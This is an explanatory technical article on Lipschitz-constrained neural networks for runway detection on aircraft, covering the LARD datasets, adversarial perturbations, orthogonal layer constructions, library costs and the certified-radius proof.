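# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks for aircraft vision: how they are built, what they certify and what they cost

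## Runway cameras, small image perturbations and the French research programmes

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has layers built to limit how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity, and the design of the layers sets an upper bound on it that holds for every image. For an image classifier, which assigns one label to each picture, this bound and the network's scores guarantee for each prediction that no change to the image below a certain size could have altered the label. Research programmes centred on Toulouse, where Airbus is based, have developed such networks since 2018, intended for aircraft, trains and cars. A landing camera, however, needs an object detector, which must locate objects as well as label them, and this guarantee is much harder to obtain for detectors.

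### What a runway detector does

Airliners can already land automatically, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues explain in *LARD* (2023) that the equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway by a set distance. A camera and a neural network could take over part of this task, which would matter more if airlines ever fly with a single pilot.

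The usual design has three stages, which *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adopts from the Swiss company Daedalean. First, an object detector finds the runway in the camera image and draws a rectangle around it. The system then crops the image to that rectangle, and a second network locates features inside the crop, typically the four corners of the runway. From those corners, the third stage can calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway with ordinary geometry. If the detector misses the runway, the later stages have no crop to process.

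For each object it proposes, a detector outputs a box (the coordinates of its centre, its width and its height) and a confidence score. Most of these boxes cover empty ground or overlap one another, so two steps filter them. The first removes every box whose score is below a threshold, such as 0.5. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next best box that remains. Both steps are abrupt. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step keeps a runway box that scores 0.51 and removes one that scores 0.49.

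Engineers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. IoU ranges from 0% for boxes that do not overlap to 100% for identical boxes. The standard summary over a whole test set is mAP@50. To compute it, engineers sort all predicted boxes from highest to lowest score and go down the list, counting a box as correct if its IoU with a true runway is at least 50% and no earlier box has matched that runway. After each box, they calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true runways found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over object classes, so the two are equal when the only class is "runway".

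The 50% overlap (IoU) threshold in mAP@50 is lenient. Bougacha and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 object detector on simulated approaches, and it scored 96.7% at that threshold but 81.2% at 75%. The score also depends on which runways count. They trained a second detector to find runways slightly outside the permitted approach path as well as those inside it. The same boxes from this detector scored 87.0% when only runways inside the path counted and 96.7% when both kinds did.

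### The LARD images

Those approaches come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), the public dataset used for most of the runway results in this field. Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry and the engineering firm Scalian released it in 2023 because nobody had published a set of runway images seen from the front of an approaching aircraft. They rendered most of it with Google Earth Studio, which produces views from satellite imagery. The training set had 14,433 images of 32 runways, and the test set had 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways. Only 103 images were frames from real landing videos, because people had to mark the runway corners in those by hand. The collection has since grown to include more than 1,800 annotated real images, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* page. The main task assumed clear daylight, a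 fully visible runway and no second runway on which the aircraft might be landing.

LARD 2.0, from 2026, drops that last assumption. It covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, most with several runways, and has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. All the images are synthetic, and the weather is still good. Bougacha and colleagues put half the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so no test runway appears in the training images. They also trained detectors on one source at a time. The one trained on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source, so detectors trained on any simulator may not work well with a real camera.

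Distant runways take up very little of the image. The images are 1024 pixels square with a 60° field of view, and the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold. From 6,000 metres, on a normal 3° descent with the wings level, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long fills a box about 7 pixels wide and 16 tall, roughly one ten-thousandth of the image. From 280 metres, the near end of the same runway is about 140 pixels wide. If a detector places the distant box 3 pixels too far to one side, the IoU falls to 40% and the detection counts as a miss. The same error at 280 metres leaves the IoU at about 96%.

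### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a network fail. Given an image x, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than a budget ε, that does the most damage to the network's output on x + δ. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, shrinks δ if it exceeds the budget, and repeats this a few dozen times. It is a "white-box" attack, meaning that it requires access to all the network's weights.

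*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a study of a detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers, uses attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate objects, change labels, or target the class scores or box positions. Label-changing attacks do not apply when runways are the only class, but the others all work. An ordinary detector in the study had an mAP@50 of 95.1% on clean LARD images and 1.6% on a sample of 1,000 images after an attack on the box positions with ε = 1.

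The bound ε = 1 applies to the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation δ, its ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), with one term for each colour value of each pixel. A LARD image has about 3.1 million such values. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.0006, a seventh of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. If it is confined to the 7-by-16-pixel box of a distant runway, it can change each value there by about 14 steps. A small runway is therefore easy to attack, because the whole perturbation can be concentrated in a few hundred values.

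By the same arithmetic, brightening the entire image by a single step gives a δ of length 7, well outside ε = 1, and haze or a change of exposure would be further out. Random camera noise with a standard deviation of one step also has a length of about 7, but it rarely disrupts a detector because a random direction is almost never the damaging one. The attacks show how bad the worst direction is, and Lébé and colleagues treat them as a stress test for stability. The result can therefore be worrying even if sabotage of the camera feed is unlikely.

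The ℓ∞ norm, common in the verification literature, is the largest change to any single value. Results in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are not directly comparable, and converting a guarantee from one to the other weakens it. On a LARD image, a guarantee up to an ℓ2 length of 1 ensures ℓ∞ robustness only up to that same seventh of a step.

### Empirical and certified robustness

A network's empirical robustness is its score under attack. The score holds only for the attacks tried and the number of steps allowed, and a better attack may lower it. The most common way to raise it is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Lébé and colleagues point out that the gain often depends on the attack and budget used in training and may not carry over to others.

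A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation δ shorter than a radius r, whatever its pattern, changes the network's prediction for an image. If an attack of length 2 succeeds and the certified radius is 0.5, the true safe distance for that image is between 0.5 and 2, and the gap between such bounds can be wide. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, because a network can misclassify an image and provably give the same wrong answer for every small perturbation of it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the prediction is both correct and certified up to the stated ε.

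There are three main ways to obtain a certificate. Formal verification analyses a trained network with a solver or a bounding tool. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and derives a guarantee from the outputs. The third method uses the network's Lipschitz constant.

### The Lipschitz constant in one variable

Take the function f(x) = 3x. Move x by 0.1 and f(x) moves by 0.3, whatever x was, so the Lipschitz constant of f is 3. For a curved function it is the steepest slope anywhere on the curve. The sine function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The function x² has none on the whole number line, since it keeps getting steeper, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. In general, L is the smallest number for which

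|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

holds for every pair of inputs a and b.

Suppose a device reads a number x and reports "runway" whenever f(x) is above zero, and on some input f(x) = 0.6. If L is 1, x has to move by at least 0.6 before the report can change. If L is 3, a move of 0.2 might be enough. If L is unknown, we can't judge safety from the 0.6, because f might drop below zero right next to x.

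An ordinary trained network is in practice in this last position, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable and simple upper bounds on it tend to be so large that the safe distance they give is close to zero. Building the network so that L is at most 1 removes the problem. The inequality is the same as before, with ℓ2 lengths in place of distances on a line: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

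Scaling the function down does not by itself increase the safe distance. Dividing the f with L = 3 by three lowers its constant to 1, but it also lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.2, so the safe distance stays 0.2. The safe distance depends on the ratio of score to slope, so the hard part is training a network that separates its classes widely while its slope stays capped.

### DEEL, ANITI and CALM

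The Toulouse work on these networks grew out of a programme called DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning). IRT Saint Exupéry, a Toulouse technological research institute that brings together companies and public laboratories, says the idea dates from September 2017 and work began on 28 September 2018 in France and 15 May 2019 in Quebec. The Canadian side joined through CRIAQ, Quebec's aerospace research consortium, and IVADO, a data-science institute. IRT Saint Exupéry (2022) described the aim as AI that is "interpretable, robust, safe, and certifiable" for critical systems in aerospace and transport.

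In April 2019 the French government chose ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, as one of four national AI institutes, and DEEL became part of it. At that early stage, the Université de Toulouse named Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault among the industrial partners. DEEL's first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, it produced over 80 publications and eight software libraries, six of them open source. DEEL worked on Lipschitz networks alongside explainability, uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Its library for Lipschitz networks, deel-lip, supplies ready-made constrained layers. A separate DEEL group on certification wrote a white paper on machine learning in certified systems. According to ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) slides, that group also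 worked on LARD with an ANITI research chair led from ONERA.

This work continues in 2026 under a changed structure. ANITI's first funding period ended in 2024, and it now operates as an "AI Cluster", a status that runs from 2025 to 2030 according to its *A Unique Training Strategy for a Diverse and Rich Offering*. Its directors, Gratton and Redon (2024), presented a plan for 300 team members, 19 research chairs and a budget of €90 million, of which €40 million was a target for regional and industrial funding. DEEL is in its second phase. In the summer of 2026, ANITI's website listed it as a current programme under certifiable AI for critical embedded systems, and Lébé and colleagues describe it in their acknowledgements as a programme that ANITI and IRT Saint Exupéry run jointly.

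The Lipschitz work itself continues under the research chair CALM ("Certifiable Auto-supervised Large Models"). Its leaders are Mathieu Serrurier, a professor at IRIT, Toulouse's computer science laboratory, and Franck Mamalet of IRT Saint Exupéry. Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus, the first author of LARD, is a co-chair. Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF are to second engineers or doctoral students to it. Earlier work mostly trained classifiers on labelled images. According to ANITI, CALM aims to train much larger 1-Lipschitz networks on unlabelled data, to build constrained versions of newer architectures such as the transformer, and to test how well the built-in bound combines with formal verification through Decomon, Airbus's open-source verification library. CALM names satellite images, time series, language and medical imaging as domains for its pre-trained networks,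 but not runways. The landing work has stayed with DEEL, which supported both LARD 2.0 and LipSSD.

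## Layers that cannot amplify a perturbation

A deep network is a chain of simple functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. Suppose the first layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 2, and the second by a factor of at most 3. A perturbation of length 0.1 then has a length of at most 0.2 after the first layer and at most 0.6 after the second. In general, the Lipschitz constant of a chain is no larger than the product of its layers' constants:

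Lip(fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(fₙ) × … × Lip(f₂) × Lip(f₁)

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, whatever its depth. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), calls this by far the most common design.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a simple upper bound on the network's constant, but it is far too large for an ordinary network. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Such overestimates multiply over dozens of layers. A useful 1-Lipschitz network therefore needs layers that stay within the limit of 1 but come close to it, since otherwise the bound is a poor guide to what the network does.

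### The spectral norm

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. When we subtract one output from another, b cancels, so only W affects the distance between them. If we feed W every input of length 1, the outputs form an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of its axes are the singular values of W. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so it equals the layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and halves the other, the singular values are 2 and 0.5, so the constant is 2.

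The simplest way to make such a layer 1-Lipschitz is spectral normalisation, which divides W by its spectral norm and here leaves singular values of 1 and 0.25. Power iteration estimates the norm with little computation. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W, then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it is the estimate of the norm.

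Cruder upper bounds on the spectral norm take even less computation. Serrurier's *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints* lists two, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) and the largest absolute weight multiplied by the square root of the number of weights. Both are always at least as large as the spectral norm, so dividing the weights by either is safe, but it can shrink them far more than necessary. For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged and has a spectral norm of 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Dividing by the Frobenius norm would reduce the layer's output to a tenth of what the limit allows.

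### Why gradients shrink

Spectral normalisation fixes a layer's largest singular value but does not control the others, and small ones slow training. During training, each layer multiplies the gradient (the signal used to update the weights) by Wᵀ as it passes backwards through the network. If a singular value of 0.5 scales the gradient in each of ten layers, it reaches the first layer at about a thousandth of its original length, and the early layers hardly learn. Small singular values also make the scores change less with the input. If the network's real slope is 0.01 and the guarantee assumes a slope of 1, the calculated safe distance is a hundred times too small.

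The remedy, which Lébé and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, is to keep every singular value at 1. Such a matrix satisfies WWᵀ = I or WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. The first condition is possible when the layer has no more outputs than inputs, and it protects the gradient g completely:

‖Wᵀg‖² = gᵀWWᵀg = gᵀg = ‖g‖²

The second condition applies when the layer has more outputs than inputs. The forward signal then keeps its length, and the gradient loses only the part outside the directions the layer can produce. A square matrix satisfies both conditions. Researchers call all these layers orthogonal, although the rectangular ones are strictly semi-orthogonal.

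### Björck iteration

An ordinary training step changes the weights a little and so breaks orthogonality. The DEEL layers get round this by storing a free matrix, which the optimiser may change as it likes, and computing an orthogonal matrix from it at every forward pass. The computation uses an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. It starts by dividing the free matrix by its spectral norm and then repeats one update:

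M ← 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM

To see what this does, write M as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal and holds the singular values. Then MMᵀM = US³Vᵀ, so the update leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value s separately:

s ← 1.5s − 0.5s³

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.75 − 0.0625 = 0.6875. The next three steps take it to about 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, and one more brings it within about a millionth of 1. Convergence is fast near 1 because a value short of 1 by a small amount e is short by only about 1.5e² after the next step.

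Very small singular values take longer to approach 1. One that starts at 0.01 grows by about half at each step and needs ten steps to pass 0.5, and one that is exactly 0 never moves. The update makes any value above √3 negative, so the algorithm first divides the matrix by its spectral norm. The update never takes a value between 0 and 1 above 1. Stopping early therefore gives a layer that is not quite orthogonal but still 1-Lipschitz, apart from errors from rounding and from the norm estimate.

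Anil and colleagues ran 25 steps of Björck iteration. Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, found that 12 are enough if the software keeps its estimate of the direction the matrix stretches most from one training step to the next. They also tried other ways of making a matrix orthogonal within the same network. QR factorisation, a textbook method, gave similar speed and accuracy. Cholesky decomposition was faster but less accurate, and it passed their orthogonality tests only when they loosened the tolerance from the usual 0.0001 to 0.05. They kept Björck iteration because it uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well.

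An older approach adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from I. Brau and colleagues note that a gradient step on this penalty, with the right step size, is exactly one Björck update. But the penalty competes with the network's main objective, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee. Computing M from the free matrix instead enforces the constraint throughout training. After training, engineers store M and discard the free matrix, so the deployed layer needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

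### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks consist mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the patch under it at each position. The input has three colour channels, and later layers can have dozens or hundreds of channels of learned features. A 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights.

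A 3 × 3 convolution is also a linear layer, so it can be written as a matrix M. For a 1024 × 1024 runway image with 64 channels in and out, M has 67 million rows and 67 million columns, with the same 36,864 weights repeated along its diagonals and zeros elsewhere. M is too large for Björck iteration. Even if the iteration were feasible, the product MMᵀM would spread the weights beyond the 3 × 3 grid, and the result would no longer be a small convolution.

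Reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO) lays the kernel's weights out as a matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns, one column for each value in a 3 × 3 patch of 64 channels, makes that matrix orthogonal, and reshapes it back into a kernel. The output computed from one patch then cannot change by more than the patch itself. But patches overlap, and each pixel away from the border belongs to nine of them, so the whole layer can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of up to √9 = 3. For example, a single-channel kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3 has length 1 as a row of numbers, but if every pixel brightens by 1, every output away from the border rises by 3.

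So the layer needs a further correction, as Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, explained when they introduced the DEEL layers. For a kernel of size k, dividing by k is always safe. Serrurier's slides give a slightly smaller factor, since pixels at the border belong to fewer patches:

Λ = √[(kw − k̄(k̄ + 1)) (kh − k̄(k̄ + 1)) / (wh)], with k̄ = (k − 1)/2

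For a 3 × 3 kernel on a map of width w = 32 and height h = 32, this gives 2.94 instead of 3. The factor reflects the average pixel, so it is not quite the upper bound that the slides describe. After the correction, the uniform kernel above still amplifies the worst input by about 1.5% on this map and by less than 0.1% on a 1024 × 1024 map.

With the correction, RKO gives a layer that is 1-Lipschitz (up to that small excess) but generally not orthogonal. The uniform kernel becomes an averaging filter, which leaves an evenly lit area unchanged but shrinks a checkerboard pattern to a ninth of its strength, so gradients with such patterns still fade.

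### Exactly orthogonal convolutions

A convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel mixes the channels at each pixel separately, so it is orthogonal whenever its matrix is orthogonal. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation), which Li and colleagues published in 2019, builds larger kernels from pieces that are almost as simple.

The key piece is a 1 × 2 kernel. Take a matrix N that projects the channel vector of a pixel onto half of the available directions, so that I − N projects it onto the other half. At position i, the layer outputs

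Nxᵢ + (I − N)xᵢ₋₁

Each pixel keeps one half of its content and receives the other half from its neighbour. The two halves are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and each half of each pixel appears exactly once in the output. The total length therefore stays the same, provided that the image wraps around at its edges, as the proofs assume.

BCOP chains several such 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 kernels with one 1 × 1 kernel and merges them into a single kernel by block convolution. Two pairs and a 1 × 1 kernel make a 3 × 3 kernel. A chain of orthogonal layers stays orthogonal if all of them preserve lengths forwards or all of them preserve lengths backwards. BCOP cannot produce every orthogonal convolution. Li and colleagues found a 2 × 2 orthogonal kernel that no 2 × 2 BCOP kernel can represent, though a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel can.

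BCOP on its own does not generally support a stride, which detectors use to shrink the feature map as they go deeper. A layer with stride 2 computes an output only at every second position in each direction. The usual workaround folds each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four times as many channels and then applies a convolution without stride. Orthogonalisation time grows with the cube of the number of channels, so the workaround is s⁶ times slower for stride s, or 64 times slower for stride 2.

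Boissin and colleagues solved this with adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC). They noticed that RKO is exactly orthogonal when the stride equals the kernel size. The patches then don't overlap, so RKO only rearranges the pixels and applies an orthogonal matrix to each patch, with no need for a correction factor. To build a convolution with kernel size k and stride s, AOC merges a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − s with an RKO kernel of size s and stride s. For a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2, both kernels are 2 × 2.

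The number of channels between the two layers matters because chaining a layer that preserves lengths only forwards to one that preserves them only backwards does not, in general, give an orthogonal layer. The construction works if this number equals the number of input channels or the number of output channels divided by s², whichever is larger, where s is the stride. For example, a layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels with stride 2 needs 64 channels in between. AOC works for every stride up to the kernel size, and no orthogonal kernel exists for larger strides.

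A dilated convolution spreads out its weights, so a 3 × 3 kernel with dilation 2 reads every second pixel and covers a 5 × 5 area. This is the same as splitting the image into four interleaved smaller images and convolving each with the undilated kernel. Splitting only rearranges pixels, so an orthogonal kernel stays orthogonal when dilated, provided the padding at the edges is adjusted to match. Grouped convolutions, which handle the channels in separate blocks, are orthogonal if each block is. Transposed convolutions, which enlarge a feature map, use the transpose of the matrix of the corresponding convolution.

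### Other constructions

Some methods give up orthogonality and keep only the limit. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply each column i of a weight matrix P by

dᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

The sum measures how much column i overlaps with all the columns, itself included. If the columns are perpendicular, only the column's own squared length remains, so the rescaling makes the matrix exactly orthogonal. If they overlap, the rescaling leaves them shorter than unit length. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have sums of 1.6, and the rescaling takes the singular values from 1.26 and 0.63 to 1 and 0.5. For convolutions, Prach and Lampert compute the sums by convolving the kernel with itself, which avoids building the giant matrix. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024),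 in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, generalised the idea with a setting that moves gradually from AOL to spectral normalisation. Their estimate approaches the norm from above, so it guarantees the limit at any setting, whereas power iteration approaches the norm from below.

SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), from Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the limit into a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input:

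h(x) = x − 2WD⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b)

Here σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and D is a diagonal matrix of sums much like AOL's. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, the formula reduces to x − 2·max(x, 0), which equals −|x|. The slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so the layer is nonlinear but keeps a steepness of 1. The layer's first implementation needed a correction before the Lipschitz limit held.

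Two further methods make a layer orthogonal by construction, starting from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one whose transpose is −A. The Cayley method computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For convolutions, it works on the Fourier transform of the image, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix product for each frequency, and it needs that transform both in training and at inference. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) approximates the exponential of A with the first few terms of I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. The original version applies these terms to each image one after another, so a single layer performs several convolutions every time it runs.

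The last approach changes the optimiser instead of the layer. The weights start out as orthogonal matrices, and each training step moves them along the curved surface that such matrices form, so they stay orthogonal. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt, a recent network that uses this approach, replaces convolutions with orthogonal channel mixing and fixed shifts of the feature map.

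The next table gives timings as multiples of an unconstrained network's. The BCOP, AOC, SOC and Cayley timings come from one benchmark by Boissin and colleagues, which used a ResNet-34 (a standard 34-layer image classifier) on 224-pixel images in batches of 128. The RKO timing comes from Lébé and colleagues' detector, which uses RKO for most of its constrained convolutions.

| Construction | What it guarantees | Training time | Inference time |
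|---|---|---|---|
| RKO | Constant of 1 after the correction; orthogonal if stride equals kernel size | About 2× | 1× |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 2.85× | 1.25× |
| AOC | Orthogonal, with stride and dilation | 1.75× | 1.06× |
| SOC | Orthogonal up to the cut-off of the series | 4.86× | 8.55× |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 4.27× | 4.94× |
| AOL | Constant of at most 1 | Not in the benchmark | Ordinary convolution once stored |
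| SLL | Constant of at most 1, residual layer | Not in the benchmark | Two convolutions per layer |
| Manifold optimisation | Orthogonal matrices, no kernels | Not in the benchmark | Ordinary matrix product |

For a camera on an aircraft, the last column matters most. The Fourier step in Cayley takes more computation as images get larger, and runway detectors use images with about twenty times as many pixels as the benchmark's. RKO and AOC produce an ordinary kernel, and the computation needed to construct it does not depend on image size. Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, architecture and the size of perturbation the designer wants to cover.

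### Activations: GroupSort

A network needs nonlinear functions, called activations, between its linear layers. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are all 1-Lipschitz, but ReLU doesn't make full use of the slope the constraint allows. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so no gradient passes through there.

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed, splits a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group from largest to smallest. The version with groups of two is also known as MaxMin, and it turns both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the signal and, during backpropagation, of the gradient. It is nonlinear because the order depends on the values.

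The absolute value |x| illustrates the difference between GroupSort and ReLU. With GroupSort, an orthogonal layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a second orthogonal layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, with a slope of magnitude 1 on either side of zero. With ReLU, the same first layer gives |x|/√2 in one entry and 0 in the other, and an output layer of spectral norm 1 that treats the two entries alike returns |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|. This loss of slope is one reason why 1-Lipschitz networks with GroupSort can represent functions that their ReLU counterparts cannot, although residual layers such as SLL avoid the problem even when they use ReLU.

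### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarising small windows. Averaging a 2 × 2 window has a constant of 0.5, half the allowed 1, unless we multiply the result by 2. ℓ2-norm pooling takes the square root of the sum of squares, so a window containing 3, 0, 4 and 0 becomes 5, whereas averaging gives 1.75. This preserves gradient lengths as long as the windows do not overlap. Overlap can raise the constant, as it does in convolutions. For example, 3 × 3 max pooling that moves one pixel at a time has a constant of 3, because each input feeds up to nine windows.

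Lipschitz-constrained networks cannot use batch normalisation, which most image networks rely on to keep signals at a steady size. It subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 is therefore amplified a hundredfold, and nothing limits how small the deviation may be. Constrained networks can still subtract the mean, since subtracting a fixed number does not change the distance between two inputs. Subtracting the mean without dividing is called batch centring.

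A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can also raise the Lipschitz constant above 1. The constants of the two branches add, so x + f(x) can have a constant of 2 even if f is 1-Lipschitz. ResNet-34 has sixteen such blocks, and the composition rule would then allow a constant of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. One fix is to use a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)f(x), with a learned α between 0 and 1. Another is to split the channels in two, apply f to one half and leave the other half unchanged.

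### Rescaling that raises the constant

Without batch normalisation, the values in an orthogonal network can shrink from layer to layer. An orthogonal layer that goes from 64 channels to 128 at the same resolution preserves the length of the signal but spreads it over twice as many values, so the typical value shrinks by a factor of √2. After several such layers the values are small, and the network is harder to train.

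In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) counter this in networks that label every pixel of an image. They multiply each convolution's output by √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of connections into and out of the layer. In the example this factor is √(128/64) = √2, which restores the typical value and lets batch centring replace batch normalisation. Lébé and colleagues use the same factor in one version of their detector to improve accuracy.

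The gain reduces robustness, because the layer's constant is now √2 too. If every layer in a chain has this factor, the intermediate widths cancel, and the product depends only on the first and last channel counts. For a chain that goes from 3 colour channels to 512 features, the constant is √(512/3), or about 13. The network's bound is still known, so it can provide a guarantee, but the same difference in scores now guarantees robustness only to perturbations about a thirteenth as large.

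### Attention has no finite constant

Transformers, which are used in language models and many recent vision systems, rely on attention. An attention layer takes a set of vectors called tokens, which can represent patches of an image. It compares each token with all the others by multiplying them together, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Because the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged, the layer's slope has no fixed limit.

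For example, suppose the tokens in a dot-product self-attention layer are single numbers, q, R and −R, with q at 0. The scores for the first token are q², qR and −qR, which are all 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If q rises by a tiny amount δ, the weights shift towards R by an amount proportional to δR. The layer then multiplies the weights by tokens of size R, so the output moves by about 2R²δ/3. The slope is about 67 for R = 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the Lipschitz constant finite, but it would still grow with the square of that limit.

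One replacement for dot-product attention scores tokens by their squared distance, which gives a finite bound, though the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with a Lipschitz-continuous version. Brau and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet certified a transformer for perturbations as large as those certified for convolutional networks. Lébé and colleagues leave transformer-based detectors out of their work because they regard the problem as open, so the runway detection results all concern convolutional networks.

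### The libraries and what they cost

DEEL's first library, deel-lip, works with Keras and TensorFlow, and deel-torchlip is its PyTorch counterpart. According to Serrurier's slides, deel-lip provides layers, activations, weight initialisers, and tools to monitor the constraint during training. It can also export a trained network as ordinary layers.

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer PyTorch library from the same programme, which brings together methods previously spread across separate and often unmaintained code. It contains AOC, AOL, SLL and a version of SOC that computes the exponential kernel once per training step instead of once per image. It also has five ways to make a matrix orthogonal, several gradient-preserving activations, batch centring, and safe forms of the skip connection. The developers test each layer by measuring its singular values,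 and in doing so they found that another group's published activation had a true Lipschitz constant of √2.

The reported training overhead, as a percentage, falls as the batch grows, because the software constructs each kernel once per step however many images the step contains. In the ResNet-34 benchmark, AOC took 75% longer than an ordinary convolution with 128 images per batch, 25% longer with 256 and 13% longer with 512. The extra time was 70 to 102 milliseconds per step. The Orthogonium paper puts the overhead at no more than 13% with 256 images, below the benchmark's 25%, and elsewhere in the paper at roughly 10%. Lébé and colleagues' detector took about twice as long to train as the unconstrained one. At inference, their detector has no overhead and AOC's was between 2% and 6%.

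The larger burden can be the time a robust network takes to train. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel images in ten classes, Boissin and colleagues trained an AOC network tuned for accuracy for 150 passes through the data. They trained one tuned for robustness, with eighteen times as many weights, for 3,000 passes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and far more images, the two networks were the same size, and training took 90 passes for accuracy and 300 for robustness.

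## From score margin to certified radius

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. A known Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the image changes, so we can calculate how much the image must change before another class could score highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, were among the first to use this calculation to certify large networks with little computation.

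### The certificate and its proof

Let F(x) be the vector of scores that a network gives an image x, and let y be the class with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the gap between that score and the runner-up's. Now add a perturbation δ. Suppose it changes the score of class y by a, and the score of some other class by b, so that the gap g between the two classes changes by a − b. Because

(a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²),

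the gap changes by at most √2 · √(a² + b²). The root √(a² + b²) is no larger than the distance the whole score vector moves, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. Therefore

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ ≥ M(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

This holds for every rival class. The right-hand side stays positive, and y stays in the lead, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

r(x) = M(x) / (L√2)

This r(x) is the certified radius.

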